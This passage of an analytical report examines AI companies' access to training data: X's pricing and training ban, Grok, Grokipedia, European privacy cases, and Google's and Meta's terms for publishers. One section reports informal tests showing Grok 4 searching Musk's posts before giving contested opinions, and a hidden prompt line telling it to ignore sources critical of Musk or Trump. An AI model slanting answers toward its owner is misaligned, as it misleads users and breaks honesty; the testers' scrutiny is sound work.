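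The new plans followed a few months later. Until then, academic researchers could collect up to 10 million posts a month for free. The table shows what outsiders had to pay in 2023. The largest plan's price comes from a report in *Wired*, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Plan | Monthly price | Posts a month | Price per 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $100 | 10,000 | $10.00 |
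| Pro | $5,000 | 1 million | $5.00 |
| Enterprise, smallest package | $42,000 | 50 million | $0.84 |

Most universities and small start-ups can't afford large collections of posts at these prices, but the leading AI developers can. X now carries about 350 million posts a day. At the enterprise rate, a year of posts would cost about $107 million, roughly 2% of the $5.1 billion that SpaceX's AI business spent on research and development in 2025. For a company of that size, a ban on training is a much greater obstacle than the fee.

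X's 2023 privacy policy gave it permission to train its own models, before it withdrew permission from others. In October 2024 it loosened its rules for third parties, according to iAfrica. The new terms, which took effect the next month, also set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects in a single day in breach of the rules. That is $15 per 1,000 posts, about 18 times the enterprise rate.

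The June 2025 ban came ten weeks after xAI bought X. Vidonne suggests that X wanted to protect the competitive value of its posts and might later sell them exclusively to chosen partners. The timing fits that explanation, but other companies restricted AI developers' access in the same period without owning a rival to ChatGPT. Reddit, for example, added protections against AI crawlers. X might have imposed the ban even if it had stayed independent, simply to charge more for its data.

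The permissions mostly favour X. Under X's pay-per-use agreement, developers may copy and display a "reasonable amount" of X's content, but may change it only to format it. In return, they let X crawl, index and store any web page on which they embed posts. A news site that accepts this agreement and embeds a politician's post thus gives X access to the surrounding article. The clause doesn't mention AI training, and neither X nor xAI has disclosed whether Grok uses pages collected this way.

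X has limited legal power over public posts. It sued Bright Data, a company that collects web data, and a federal judge in California dismissed the case in May 2024. Users own the copyright in their posts, and the judge held that X could not use state contract law to create a similar right for itself. The ruling did not rule out claims that scraping had harmed X's servers. It also doesn't help a developer that has signed X's agreement and wants to keep its account.

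### What can rivals still get?

X has continued to sell data to outside customers since its merger with xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share offering, reports that revenue from data licensing grew by $88 million in 2025 and by $12 million in the first quarter of 2026, each compared with the same period a year earlier. The accounts treat X and xAI as one business throughout, so payments between the two should not inflate these figures.

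This revenue does not show that rival AI developers can train on posts. Advertisers, banks and market researchers also buy social media data, and the revenue figures don't separate these buyers from AI companies. The licences run from one month to two years, so X could let any of them lapse within two years.

AI developers may still have two routes to X's data. KnowTechie's *X (Twitter) locks down data, no more free AI training from tweets* points out that "third-party collaborators" can still train on the data unless users opt out. X can therefore make exceptions for companies it chooses, although it has not published a list. A developer can also buy access to Grok, whose programming interface includes real-time search. This lets the developer's product use posts for grounding, but makes the developer a customer of xAI.

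X now bars rivals by contract from training large models on new posts. Rivals keep the posts they collected earlier, and they can still train on posts quoted on news sites and other pages. Nobody has published a test of whether the ban has made their models worse, or by how much.

### How much of Grok's training data comes from X?

xAI has not disclosed the share. Its description of Grok-1, the first model, lists text from the internet up to the third quarter of 2023 and material from the company's human tutors. For Grok 4, released in July 2025, it lists public internet data, data from other companies, data from users or contractors, and data that xAI generated itself. Neither description gives a mixture weight for X. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a Californian law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

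In its prospectus, SpaceX calls X a "data engine" for its AI business and says that public posts improve Grok's training and reasoning. This confirms that Grok trains on posts, but a prospectus is also meant to sell shares, and SpaceX gives no measurement of the improvement. It says several times that X's data is "subject to some limitations for certain content", without explaining there which content it means.

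The size of X's archive is a poor guide to its weight in training, as a rough calculation shows. In 2023, X reported 500 million posts a day, made up of 100 million original posts, 100 million replies, and quotes and reposts, according to Social Media Today. If original posts and replies still make up 40% of the total, X gains about 140 million of them a day. At an assumed 30 tokens each, that is about 1.5 trillion tokens a year. If posts made up 5% of a training run of 10 trillion tokens, xAI would need only a third of one year's supply, so it has enough text to make X a very large or very small part of the mixture.

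The merger has also made the value of the data harder to see. Separate companies that trade data may show a price in their accounts, but X and Grok are in the same reporting segment, so posts can pass from X to Grok without appearing in the published results. That segment, which also includes SpaceX's AI data centres, had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025.

Combining the companies also does not guarantee that their engineers will use the data well. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reported that Musk wrote in March 2026 that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures.

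### Why did Grok search for Musk's opinions?

The clearest evidence that X's owner has affected Grok's answers concerns grounding. Within two days of Grok 4's release in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering contested questions. Simon Willison, a British programmer, reproduced this by asking Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanding a one-word answer. Grok displays its searches and a summary of its reasoning, so Willison could see that it searched X for Musk's posts containing words such as "Israel" and "Gaza" before answering "Israel".

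In a similar test by Jeremy Howard, an Australian AI researcher, 54 of the 64 sources that Grok cited were about Musk. The news site TechCrunch got comparable results with questions about immigration and abortion, but not when it asked for the best type of mango. These tests were small and informal, and Grok's answers vary from one attempt to the next. They show that several people could reproduce the behaviour, but not how often ordinary users encountered it.

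Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in Grok's system prompt, the standing directions a developer gives a model before each conversation. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok searched more widely and did not look for Musk's view. He guessed that the model linked itself to xAI, and xAI to Musk, and so used Musk's posts as evidence of what its opinion should be.

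xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It changed the system prompt to require independent analysis in place of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and published the new wording.

The model ran the searches when users asked their questions, and xAI addressed the behavior within days without training a new model. The searches therefore don't show that Musk's posts had extra weight in the training data. Training may still have played a part, since something led the model to connect a question about its opinion with its owner. But it could have learned who owned xAI from news coverage, and a model trained without any X posts might have run the same search.

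Access to X did make the behaviour easier. Musk posts there constantly and Grok can search the platform directly, so Grok nearly always had something to find. An assistant with the same tendency would find little if its owner seldom commented on politics.

Instructions can also exclude sources. In February 2025, before the merger, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. One sentence was enough to keep such reporting out of Grok's answers, regardless of what the model had learned in training.

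A later instruction applied to journalism in general. In July 2025 xAI's published prompt instructed Grok to seek sources representing all sides, but also to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The prompt contained no equivalent warning about opinions on X. This could lead Grok to choose X posts over news reports, but showing that it did requires counting the sources in its answers, which later audits have done.

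### Grokipedia

xAI has also begun to produce its own reference work. In June 2025 Musk announced a plan to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", add missing information, delete errors and then train on the result. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. SpaceX now lists it among Grok's consumer products. xAI has not disclosed whether Grok trains on it, or with what weight.

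Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared nearly all of Grokipedia with English Wikipedia soon after Grokipedia opened. Grokipedia's articles were generally much longer, but much of their text closely followed Wikipedia's, including in articles without a notice crediting it. Articles on elected officials and controversial subjects differed more from their Wikipedia versions than other articles did.

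Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia also cited many more sites that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, with dozens of citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. Wikipedia's ratings are a convenient standard but not a neutral one here, since Musk founded Grokipedia because he considered Wikipedia biased. The researchers therefore also used quality ratings from outside scholars, which showed the same pattern. The comparison covers only the sources of the finished articles, so it cannot show whether xAI told Grok to use such sites or merely failed to filter them out.

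Other companies' assistants have started to cite Grokipedia. In January 2026, *The Guardian* asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and it cited Grokipedia nine times, on subjects including Iranian institutions and the historian Richard Evans. Ahrefs, a marketing software company, told *The Verge* that ChatGPT referred to Grokipedia in its answers to about 263,000 of 13.6 million questions (1.9%), and to Wikipedia in 2.9 million. Ahrefs chose the questions, so these figures may not match what ordinary users see.

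Musk keeps X's posts closed to rivals that want to train large models, but he has invited anyone to use Grokipedia for free. An owner would have little reason to give competitors an encyclopedia if he only wanted to weaken them, but good reason if he wanted his own version of events to circulate widely, even through assistants in which he had no stake. Grokipedia could also enter rivals' training data through their crawlers.

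### European posts

Data protection law has restricted X's use of its own users' posts more directly than competition law has. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X for the European Union because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. In August 2024, the Commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made that commitment permanent, and the Commission ended the case.

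The promise covered about twelve weeks of data and did not settle the main legal question, which was whether the training was lawful. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed complaints in nine countries, arguing that X needed users' consent. It criticised the Commission for focusing on safeguards and X's lack of cooperation instead of that question. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised that a developer may sometimes train on personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. Authorities must judge this case by case.

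In April 2025, two weeks after xAI bought X, the Irish Commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training on European posts. Its February 2026 inquiry is separate, and The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) describes it as part of the worldwide scrutiny of sexualised images made with Grok.

Combining the companies may have raised the cost of losing such a case. European law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and authorities can include the turnover of the offender's controlling parent company. In 2025, 4% of the AI segment's revenue was about $128 million, while 4% of SpaceX's total revenue was about $747 million. The Star also notes that SpaceX has warned investors about losing access to some markets, without making clear whether this could affect the whole company or only xAI.

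The Norwegian experiments suggest that if the Commission barred Grok from training on European posts, the loss of data would matter most in small languages such as Irish or Slovene.

### How much is exclusive access worth?

SpaceX's own definition of its 350 million daily posts includes replies, reposts and Grok's interactions with users, and the total may include posts written by AI or by accounts that AI manages. Its count of active accounts may include spam and bots. Reposts add no new text, and training on Grok's output would mostly teach a new model what an old one already produced. The number of posts useful for training is therefore smaller than the reported total, although nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

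Other sources can substitute for much of what remains. Reddit has longer discussions, news sites report the important posts, and almost any large collection of web text can teach a model grammar or history. Posts are a poor source of code, and SpaceX has turned to the programming software company Cursor. Under an April 2026 agreement, Cursor contributes data and staff to improve SpaceX's models in return for computing power.

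X is harder to replace for events that are only minutes old. If witnesses post about an explosion before any reporter arrives, an assistant with access to X can describe it first. It can also repeat false rumours, because there is little time to check them. Exclusive access therefore probably matters more for grounding than for training, and most for questions about breaking news and public opinion.

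Its commercial value is still uncertain. In March 2026 X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users, of whom 117 million used Grok's AI features. SpaceX's first figure counts people who use either service, though Social Media Today treats it as X's users alone. About four-fifths of them did not use Grok's AI features, even though X gives Grok a prominent place in its app. Those who did may have been drawn by the live posts or just by that placement.

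SpaceX expects "physical infrastructure, not models" to be the main source of advantage in AI, yet it sells that infrastructure to a direct competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power in SpaceX's data centres, although either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic became a customer of that size without having a social network. The contrast with X's posts fits the earlier calculation of when withholding pays. SpaceX would give up $15 billion a year by refusing Anthropic computing power, whereas OpenAI was reportedly paying only $2 million a year for Twitter's data when Musk cut it off.

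## Can Google and Meta make AI use of content a condition of reaching their audiences?

A newspaper that blocks OpenAI's crawlers loses little except the readers ChatGPT might have sent it. Google is harder to refuse because it also runs the search engine that many readers use to reach the newspaper. In 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised general search, where its share had been above 80% since at least 2009. If Google can make AI use of a newspaper's articles a condition of appearing in search, it gets the articles without paying a licence fee or buying the newspaper. Meta added a comparable condition to its terms for business users in October 2026.

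### Google's controls

Google's crawler, Googlebot, copies web pages for its ordinary search results. Google also uses the copies for AI Overviews, the summaries its Gemini model generates above those results, and for AI Mode, a conversational version of search. A publisher that blocks Googlebot loses its place in all three.

Publishers can refuse some AI uses through Google-Extended, which is a name that a site can list in its robots.txt file, not a separate crawler. Listing it tells Google not to train Gemini models on the site's pages or use those pages for grounding in the Gemini app. Google promised that this would not affect a site's ranking in search.

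A publisher can also add a "nosnippet" label to a page. Google then won't feed the page's text into AI Overviews or AI Mode, but it also stops showing the preview text that helps readers decide whether to click the page's ordinary search link.

The table shows the position in January 2026, before Britain introduced the rules described below.

| What the publisher does | What it prevents | What Google can still do | Cost to the publisher |
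|---|---|---|---|
| Lists Google-Extended | Training of Gemini models; grounding in the Gemini app | Use the pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and to train search's own AI | None in search, according to Google |
| Adds "nosnippet" | Use of the page's text in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Train on the page, unless the site also lists Google-Extended | Preview text in search results |
| Blocks Googlebot | New copying for search and its AI features | Keep using copies it already has | Nearly all visits from Google Search |

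During the 2025 trial over remedies for Google's search monopoly, publishers learned how narrow Google-Extended was. *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, by the Yale scholars Madhavi Singh, a lawyer, and Fiona Scott Morton, an economist, recounts testimony that Google had used articles for AI Overviews even when their publishers had opted out through Google-Extended. Google explained that the setting applied to the products of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, whereas AI Overviews belonged to the search division.

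According to an internal document, respecting the publishers' refusals would have removed about 80 billion of 160 billion tokens. Singh and Scott Morton conclude that half of publishers had opted out, but the figure measures the amount of text, and a few very large sites could account for much of that text. The 160 billion tokens were probably a specialised collection, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 on nearly twice as many in 2020.

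Google's documents list several options it considered for giving publishers more choice. One would have let publishers refuse AI training while staying fully in search, and another would have allowed training but kept their articles out of AI Overviews. Google chose none of these and decided instead to "silently update" its policy. The documents are strong evidence that the link between search and AI was a business decision, because Google's staff thought the two uses could be separated.

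Publishers seem to have been wary of using Google-Extended from the start. Singh and Scott Morton cite a Reuters Institute count in which 79% of leading American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers but only 36% blocked Google's AI use. Fear of losing search traffic may explain the gap, but the Institute also noted that OpenAI's crawler came first and that ChatGPT was better known.

That fear may have had some basis. *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, reports that Grossman and colleagues found that sites blocking Google's AI crawler appeared less often in AI Overviews. The finding does not prove that Google penalises these sites, because large newspapers block the crawler more often than other sites do and may differ in ways that affect how often an overview cites them.

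### Why publishers accept

A publisher that stays in Google Search now gets fewer readers from it. In a Pew Research Center study, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to a results page with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to a page without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1% of visits. Part of the gap may arise because Google shows summaries most often for simple questions, which people can settle without reading further. A study designed to isolate the effect of the summaries found that they reduced daily visits to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

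News sites may have lost less traffic from Google than other sites. Digital Content Next, a trade association for publishers, reported that visits from Google to its members fell by a median of 10% in a year. The decline was 7% for news sites and 14% for others. Google, however, says that total clicks from search have stayed roughly stable. One study found that AI Overviews increased activity on Reddit, especially in small and medium-sized communities.

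Even a publisher that loses readers this way may be better off accepting than leaving. It will accept AI use without payment if

**value of visits from search > value of visits lost to AI answers + licence fee it could otherwise charge**

Suppose a newspaper gets visits worth $10 million a year from Google, AI answers reduce those visits by 15%, and any developer would pay $1 million a year for a separate AI licence. The table compares Google with a small search engine that has the same AI features and with a developer that has no search engine.

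| | Google | Small search engine | Developer without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of visits sent | $10 million | $200,000 | $0 |
| Visits lost to AI answers | $1.5 million | $30,000 | $0 |
| Licence fee given up | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gain or loss from accepting without payment | +$7.5 million | −$830,000 | −$1 million |

The newspaper accepts Google's terms and refuses the other two. Its articles are equally useful to all three companies for training, but only Google can offer enough readers that it doesn't have to pay for them. Even if AI answers took 80% of the visits, the newspaper would still be $1 million better off staying with Google than leaving.

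The calculation may also explain why Google signed relatively few licences while OpenAI was signing many. Singh and Scott Morton cite a Bloomberg report in which publishers said Google felt less pressure to buy because it uses the same crawler to collect text for search and AI.

### The monopsony argument

A monopsony is a market with one dominant buyer, just as a monopoly has one dominant seller. In the textbook example, a town's only large employer can pay low wages because workers have nowhere else to go. Singh and Scott Morton argue that Google holds this position over publishers. It gives them visits rather than money for their pages, and it has been taking more of their content while sending fewer visits.

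Their legal case rests on Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American law against monopolisation. A company violates it if it has monopoly or monopsony power and gained or kept that power by excluding competition. To establish that power, they rely on Mehta's 2024 ruling. A search engine needs publishers' pages to build its index, so they argue that the dominant seller of search must also be the dominant buyer of those pages.

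Singh and Scott Morton also argue that Google engages in tying, which means refusing to deal in one product unless the other side accepts a second. In this case, a publisher can get into the search index only if it also supplies content for AI. A tie requires two distinct products, and to show that search indexing and AI use are distinct, they point out that publishers already sell AI rights separately to OpenAI, Amazon and others, and that Google ran a search index for years without using it for generative AI. They cite publishers' repeated requests for a way to refuse AI use as evidence of coercion.

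Singh and Scott Morton argue that Google can't excuse harm to suppliers by showing that AI Overviews make search better for users. They cite a 2002 appeals court decision about pay phones in Oklahoma, where Southwestern Bell had secured the best locations with long contracts. The court held that harm to the owners of those locations was enough to support the claim, even without proof that callers were harmed.

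They also describe harm to other search engines. DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and Qwant can't demand publishers' content for AI on the same terms, so they would have to pay for something Google gets free. This cost disadvantage is the part of the argument closest to foreclosure, although Google doesn't stop publishers from selling to its rivals.

Several steps in this argument are open to challenge. Mehta found that Google had a monopoly in selling search to users. Singh and Scott Morton at one point treat this as a finding of monopsony power over publishers. Mehta made no such finding, although the inference is reasonable. American courts have also become reluctant to condemn ties automatically, particularly in software, and usually weigh benefits against harms. In 2018 the Supreme Court counted benefits to shoppers when it assessed American Express's rules for merchants, and Google could ask for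 similar treatment, since search also serves two groups. Google could also point to the "nosnippet" label, which lets a publisher keep a page out of AI Overviews without leaving search. That doesn't defeat the claim, because a publisher that uses the label loses its preview text, and the label doesn't keep the page out of training.

### Should courts settle copyright first?

ICLE agrees that AI Overviews appear to take visits from publishers but thinks competition law is the wrong remedy. In its view, the publishers' real complaint is that Google uses their work without paying, and copyright law should decide whether Google needs permission. Courts have not yet settled that question. If competition authorities order opt-outs or payments before they do, they may give publishers a right that copyright law would deny them.

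ICLE offers three cases to show that the harm doesn't depend on Google's dominance. A new AI company with no market power could publish the same summaries. Google could offer them in the Gemini app, separately from search. Or Google could pay a few favoured publishers and ignore the rest. Publishers might lose readers in each case, yet competition law would hardly apply.

The first two cases show that competition law can't protect publishers from every AI summary, but neither involves the tie that Singh and Scott Morton object to. A newspaper can block a new AI company's crawler without losing the readers Google sends it, but it would lose those readers if it blocked Googlebot.

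The copyright question affects how much the tie costs publishers. If training is lawful without permission, the licence fee in the calculation above shrinks to what developers would pay for paywalled archives and live feeds. If training requires permission, publishers who accept Google's condition give up something with a clear market price. A court could decide the tying claim before the copyright question, but would have trouble calculating the damages.

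ICLE sees a stronger case for protecting rival AI companies. Google puts its own AI answer at the top of the world's most popular search engine, so users may never open ChatGPT or Claude, whose developers have no comparable way to reach people. ICLE wants authorities to investigate this, though it notes that ChatGPT and Claude have grown without a search engine. Both theories could be true, since Google could get cheap text from publishers and also use its search page to keep users away from rivals, and each advantage would make the other more valuable.

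### Where the cases stand

The American search case against Google has so far given publishers no new way to refuse AI use of their content. The Justice Department asked Judge Mehta to make Google offer an AI opt-out that would not affect publishers' search listings. His remedies ruling in September 2025 did not include one, although it restricted Google's exclusive distribution contracts and required the company to share some search data with competitors. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department did so in February.

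Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *The Hollywood Reporter*, sued Google in the same court on 12 September 2025, ten days after that ruling. Penske makes much the same claim as Singh and Scott Morton, and says its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third from its peak by the end of 2024. It can point to Mehta's finding that Google monopolised search, but it must still prove Google's power over publishers and the harm to its business. The education company Chegg had filed a similar suit in February.

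The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and YouTube creators, and whether it gives itself access to content that rival developers can't get on comparable terms. ICLE's paper, which covers events up to July 2026, describes the investigation as under way. European law may suit publishers better than American law, because a dominant company can break it by imposing unfair prices or conditions, even if it excludes no one.

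In 2024, France's competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking promises it had made in a dispute over payments for news. Google had used publishers' content in Bard, now called Gemini, without telling them. It had also given them no way to refuse this use without affecting how their articles appeared in other Google products.

Brazil's competition authority closed an investigation into Google in 2024. Its economists had found that Google had no incentive to exclude rivals and that there was a net flow of visits from Google to publishers' sites. The authority reopened the investigation in 2026 and added AI Overviews. The earlier findings concerned short extracts under search links, and people usually had to click the links to learn more.

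Britain has gone furthest in restricting this. In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and similar features, and to let them refuse its use for training and fine-tuning. The CMA had first proposed to leave out fine-tuning, but publishers persuaded it that Google could use this gap to get around the rule. A later requirement obliges Google to rank ordinary results, including those within AI Overviews, by objective criteria.

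Opting out may do little for a publisher that does it alone. If one of ten newspapers withdraws its report on a rail strike, Google can write the summary from the other nine, and readers still won't click. The newspaper loses its link in the summary and gets few visits back. Opting out is more effective if many publishers do it together. The CMA's rule gives publishers control over their content but doesn't guarantee that Google will pay for it.

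### What Google pays for

Google has recently begun to pay more publishers through two programmes. The first, the "AI contribution pilot", pays for grounding, that is, for content that contributed significantly to answers in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Participating publishers see a monthly sum in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* put the number of participants at roughly 100.

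Google decides which articles made a significant contribution and how much that is worth. Its dashboard does not explain the calculation, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the scheme looked more like legal cover than real payment. Publishers can leave the pilot at any time, but doing so does not take their articles out of AI Overviews. The pilot therefore pays publishers some money but still leaves AI use of their content a condition of reaching Google's audience.

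The second programme is the News AI pilot, which Google announced in December 2025 with partners including *The Guardian*, *Der Spiegel*, *El País* and *The Washington Post*. Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* describes AI-written overviews of articles on the participating publications' Google News pages, and commercial partnerships in which Google pays for "extended display rights" and for methods of delivering content.

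By 15 October 2026 the pilot included more than 400 publications, including new members CNN, the *Financial Times* and Axios. CNN had changed owners nine days earlier. In an announcement reprinted by the trade magazine Editor & Publisher as *CNN announces AI partnership with Google*, CNN promised Google "enhanced content rights enabling experimental features in Google products" for several years. A CNN executive said the company would receive compensation for the delivery and use of its intellectual property "in connection with AI products".

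Press reports differ on whether Google is allowed to train on CNN's journalism. *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN* (Keys, 2026) and *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?* (Katz, 2026) say it is. A Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google's AI news program* (2026), describes a licence for generative AI features and does not mention training.

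The companies have confirmed only that Google can use CNN's content in AI products. "Enhanced content rights" could include training, as could News Corp's licence to "enhance" OpenAI's products, but the phrase could just as well refer to article summaries. The statements Keys quotes do not mention training, so his account of the deal goes further than CNN's.

Google may have wanted training rights from the pilot's members. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026) summarised a report by The Information that Google was asking them for broad permissions, which could include training, and that publishers that declined would eventually lose the fees they received through Google News. If the report is right, Google attached a condition to payments as well as to search traffic. A publisher that already depends on the fee would find the offer hard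 to decline, even if the permission were worth more than the fee.

The two programmes also weaken one part of the monopsony argument, since a buyer with complete power would not need to pay. Google may be paying for material its crawler can't supply, because it expects courts and regulators to require payment, or for both reasons. The News AI pilot began in the same month as the European investigation, which fits the second explanation.

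### Meta's commercial terms

Meta imposed its condition through its commercial terms, which apply to anyone who uses Facebook or Instagram for business, such as a shop that buys advertisements or a newspaper that posts links to its articles. Under the terms of October 2026, Meta could crawl business users' own websites and use the material to develop its products. Continuing to use Meta's services counted as acceptance.

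The terms would have covered more than what users upload. When a newspaper posts a headline and a link on Facebook, the full article stays on its own site, but the terms would have given Meta permission to collect the article too. They could also have made robots.txt less useful, because a company with a contractual licence does not need Europe's exception for text and data mining. A newspaper that refused Meta's crawler in robots.txt might therefore still have permitted it through its Facebook page.

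Meta deleted the word "train" from the terms, but that alone would not rule out training, since Meta's AI models are products and training is the main way to develop them. The CMA faced a similar problem with Google when it added fine-tuning to its opt-out. A publisher wanting certainty would need an explicit ban on training.

Publishers objected in letters, and the terms led to a lawsuit in Norway. British authorities opened an investigation on 30 October. Meta has since paused the change indefinitely.

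Meta probably has less power over newspapers than Google does. Visits from Facebook to news sites fell by 48% in 2023 alone, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat published by the Reuters Institute. If Facebook now brings the newspaper in the earlier example $500,000 a year, the newspaper would do better to leave Facebook than to give up a $1 million licence. Meta pays for some news licences, so a fee is a realistic alternative for large publishers.

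A small shop, by contrast, may find most of its customers through Instagram, and no developer would pay to license its product pages, so it would probably accept the terms readily. Meta might therefore have collected more content under its terms from shops, restaurants and small local newspapers than from national news organisations, which have lawyers to object and content they could sell to developers.

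The terms also had a legal limit, because a business can license only what it owns. A newspaper's website usually carries agency reports, freelance articles and photographs that belong to others, and the employee who manages its Facebook page can't license that material to Meta by continuing to post. Meta would still have needed another licence or a legal exception, such as fair use, to use it.

In July 2026, France's competition authority ordered Meta to negotiate in good faith with publishers over payments for news. The authority accused Meta of imposing its own method of calculating payments while withholding the information publishers needed to judge its offers, according to ICLE. The case is about displaying news, not training on it, but the imbalance between Meta and publishers is similar.

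| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| What the company controls | Visits from search | Audiences and advertising on Facebook and Instagram |
| How it attaches the condition | One crawler for search and its AI features | Terms that users accept by continuing |
| Content the condition reaches | Nearly any site that wants to appear in search | Websites of businesses that use Meta's services |
| Cost of refusing completely | Nearly all search visits | Facebook and Instagram as business channels |
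| Position in December 2026 | In use; Britain requires an opt-out | Paused indefinitely |

Neither condition is exclusive, so a newspaper that accepts Google's terms can still sell a licence to OpenAI or Anthropic. The conditions are therefore less likely to deny competitors text than to give Google and Meta more of it, at a lower price than competitors pay. But if the conditions reduce publishers' income enough to force some to close or stop reporting, every developer would lose that material.

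### What the companies already host

Google and Meta don't need a crawler to collect material from their own platforms. YouTube creators license their videos to Google when they upload them. They can keep other developers from training on the videos, but they have no comparable way to refuse Google, as Singh and Scott Morton point out. Google told CNBC in June 2025 that it trains on only a subset of YouTube's videos and respects particular agreements with creators and media companies, but it did not disclose which videos it uses.

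Users upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 263 million hours a year. An hour of continuous speech is roughly 12,000 tokens. If a third of the uploads were speech, one year's transcripts would supply about a trillion tokens, which is similar to the earlier estimate for a year of posts on X. Much of this would be repetitive or useless for training, but the videos also show things that a transcript can't, such as how people move and how objects fall. Google uses YouTube videos to train both Gemini and its video generator, Veo.

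Google's rivals have obtained some YouTube content. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos, which is less than a day and a half of uploads to the site. Google can use far more than its rivals, including new videos as they arrive, without breaking YouTube's terms or getting around its technical defences.

Google also gets news through YouTube, where broadcasters post much of their reporting to reach viewers. A television station could block Google-Extended to keep its website out of Gemini's training data and still give Google the same reports by posting them as videos, unless it has negotiated an exception. The Commission's investigation covers these videos as well as web pages, so a decision about search alone would leave the use of videos unresolved.

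Meta has a comparable collection of public posts. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in February 2024 that Facebook and Instagram held hundreds of billions of public images and tens of billions of public videos, which the company estimated was larger than the Common Crawl dataset. Meta trained an early image generator, Emu, on 1.1 billion images paired with text. A Meta executive told an Australian Senate inquiry in September 2024 that the company had used adults' public posts going back to 2007.

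Meta says it does not train on private messages between friends and family. In the European Union, it began training on adults' public posts in May 2025, after a German court refused to stop it. People there can object, but an objection does not cover other people's posts, so a photograph of someone who has objected can still enter the training data if a friend posts it publicly.

Posts and videos can replace only some of what publishers sell. They are good sources of everyday speech, images and opinion, and could be especially useful in languages with few websites, but they contain fewer long, edited reports. A newspaper may post on Facebook that a council has approved its budget, but explain where the money goes only in the article. The October terms would have let Meta collect that article from the newspaper's website.

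## Do news outlets sell to the AI companies their owners have a stake in?

Google and Meta can set conditions because publishers need the audiences they provide. An owner has more direct influence because he can tell his own newspaper whom to sell to. If owners used this influence to help AI companies they have invested in, their outlets would license to those companies early and on good terms, and would delay or refuse sales to competitors. The timing is easy to check from the dates of announced deals, but most prices and terms are secret.

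### *The Washington Post*

Jeff Bezos owns all of *The Washington Post* but less than a tenth of Amazon, where he is executive chair. Amazon makes the Nova models and the assistant Alexa+, and it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, whose Claude models also run parts of Alexa+. Bezos also backs Perplexity, according to Digital Watch's *Publishers set to earn from Comet Plus, Perplexity's new initiative*.

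These holdings give him little financial reason to have the *Post* favour Amazon. Suppose he holds 9% of Amazon and Amazon pays the newspaper $20 million a year. He owns all of the newspaper, so he gains the full $20 million and bears $1.8 million of Amazon's cost, which leaves him $18.2 million ahead before tax. Each dollar the *Post* took off Amazon's price would cost him a dollar at the newspaper and save him nine cents at Amazon. Refusing to sell to Amazon's competitors would be a bad deal for him for the same reason.

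The *Post* has sold widely. The first entry in the table comes from a list of deals in J.S. Held's *AI Content Licensing Deals for Textual Works*.

| Date | Buyer | Bezos's interest in the buyer | Announced use |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Dow Jones, part of News Corp | None known | Not described |
| February 2025 | Amazon | Founder and large shareholder | News answers in Alexa+ |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | None known at the time | Summaries, quotes and links in ChatGPT |
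| October 2025 | Perplexity | Investor | Paywalled articles for subscribers to Comet Plus |
| December 2025 | Google | Early investor in 1998; present holding unknown | New AI features in Google News |

The *Post*'s deal with Amazon came eight weeks before its deal with OpenAI, but many other publishers also had deals with Amazon by then. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported in December that Amazon was approaching news publishers generally about the new Alexa. When Amazon introduced Alexa+, it listed the *Post* third among 11 publishers and groups and said more than 200 other outlets were taking part. The list appears in a passage about grounding, and Amazon didn't mention training.

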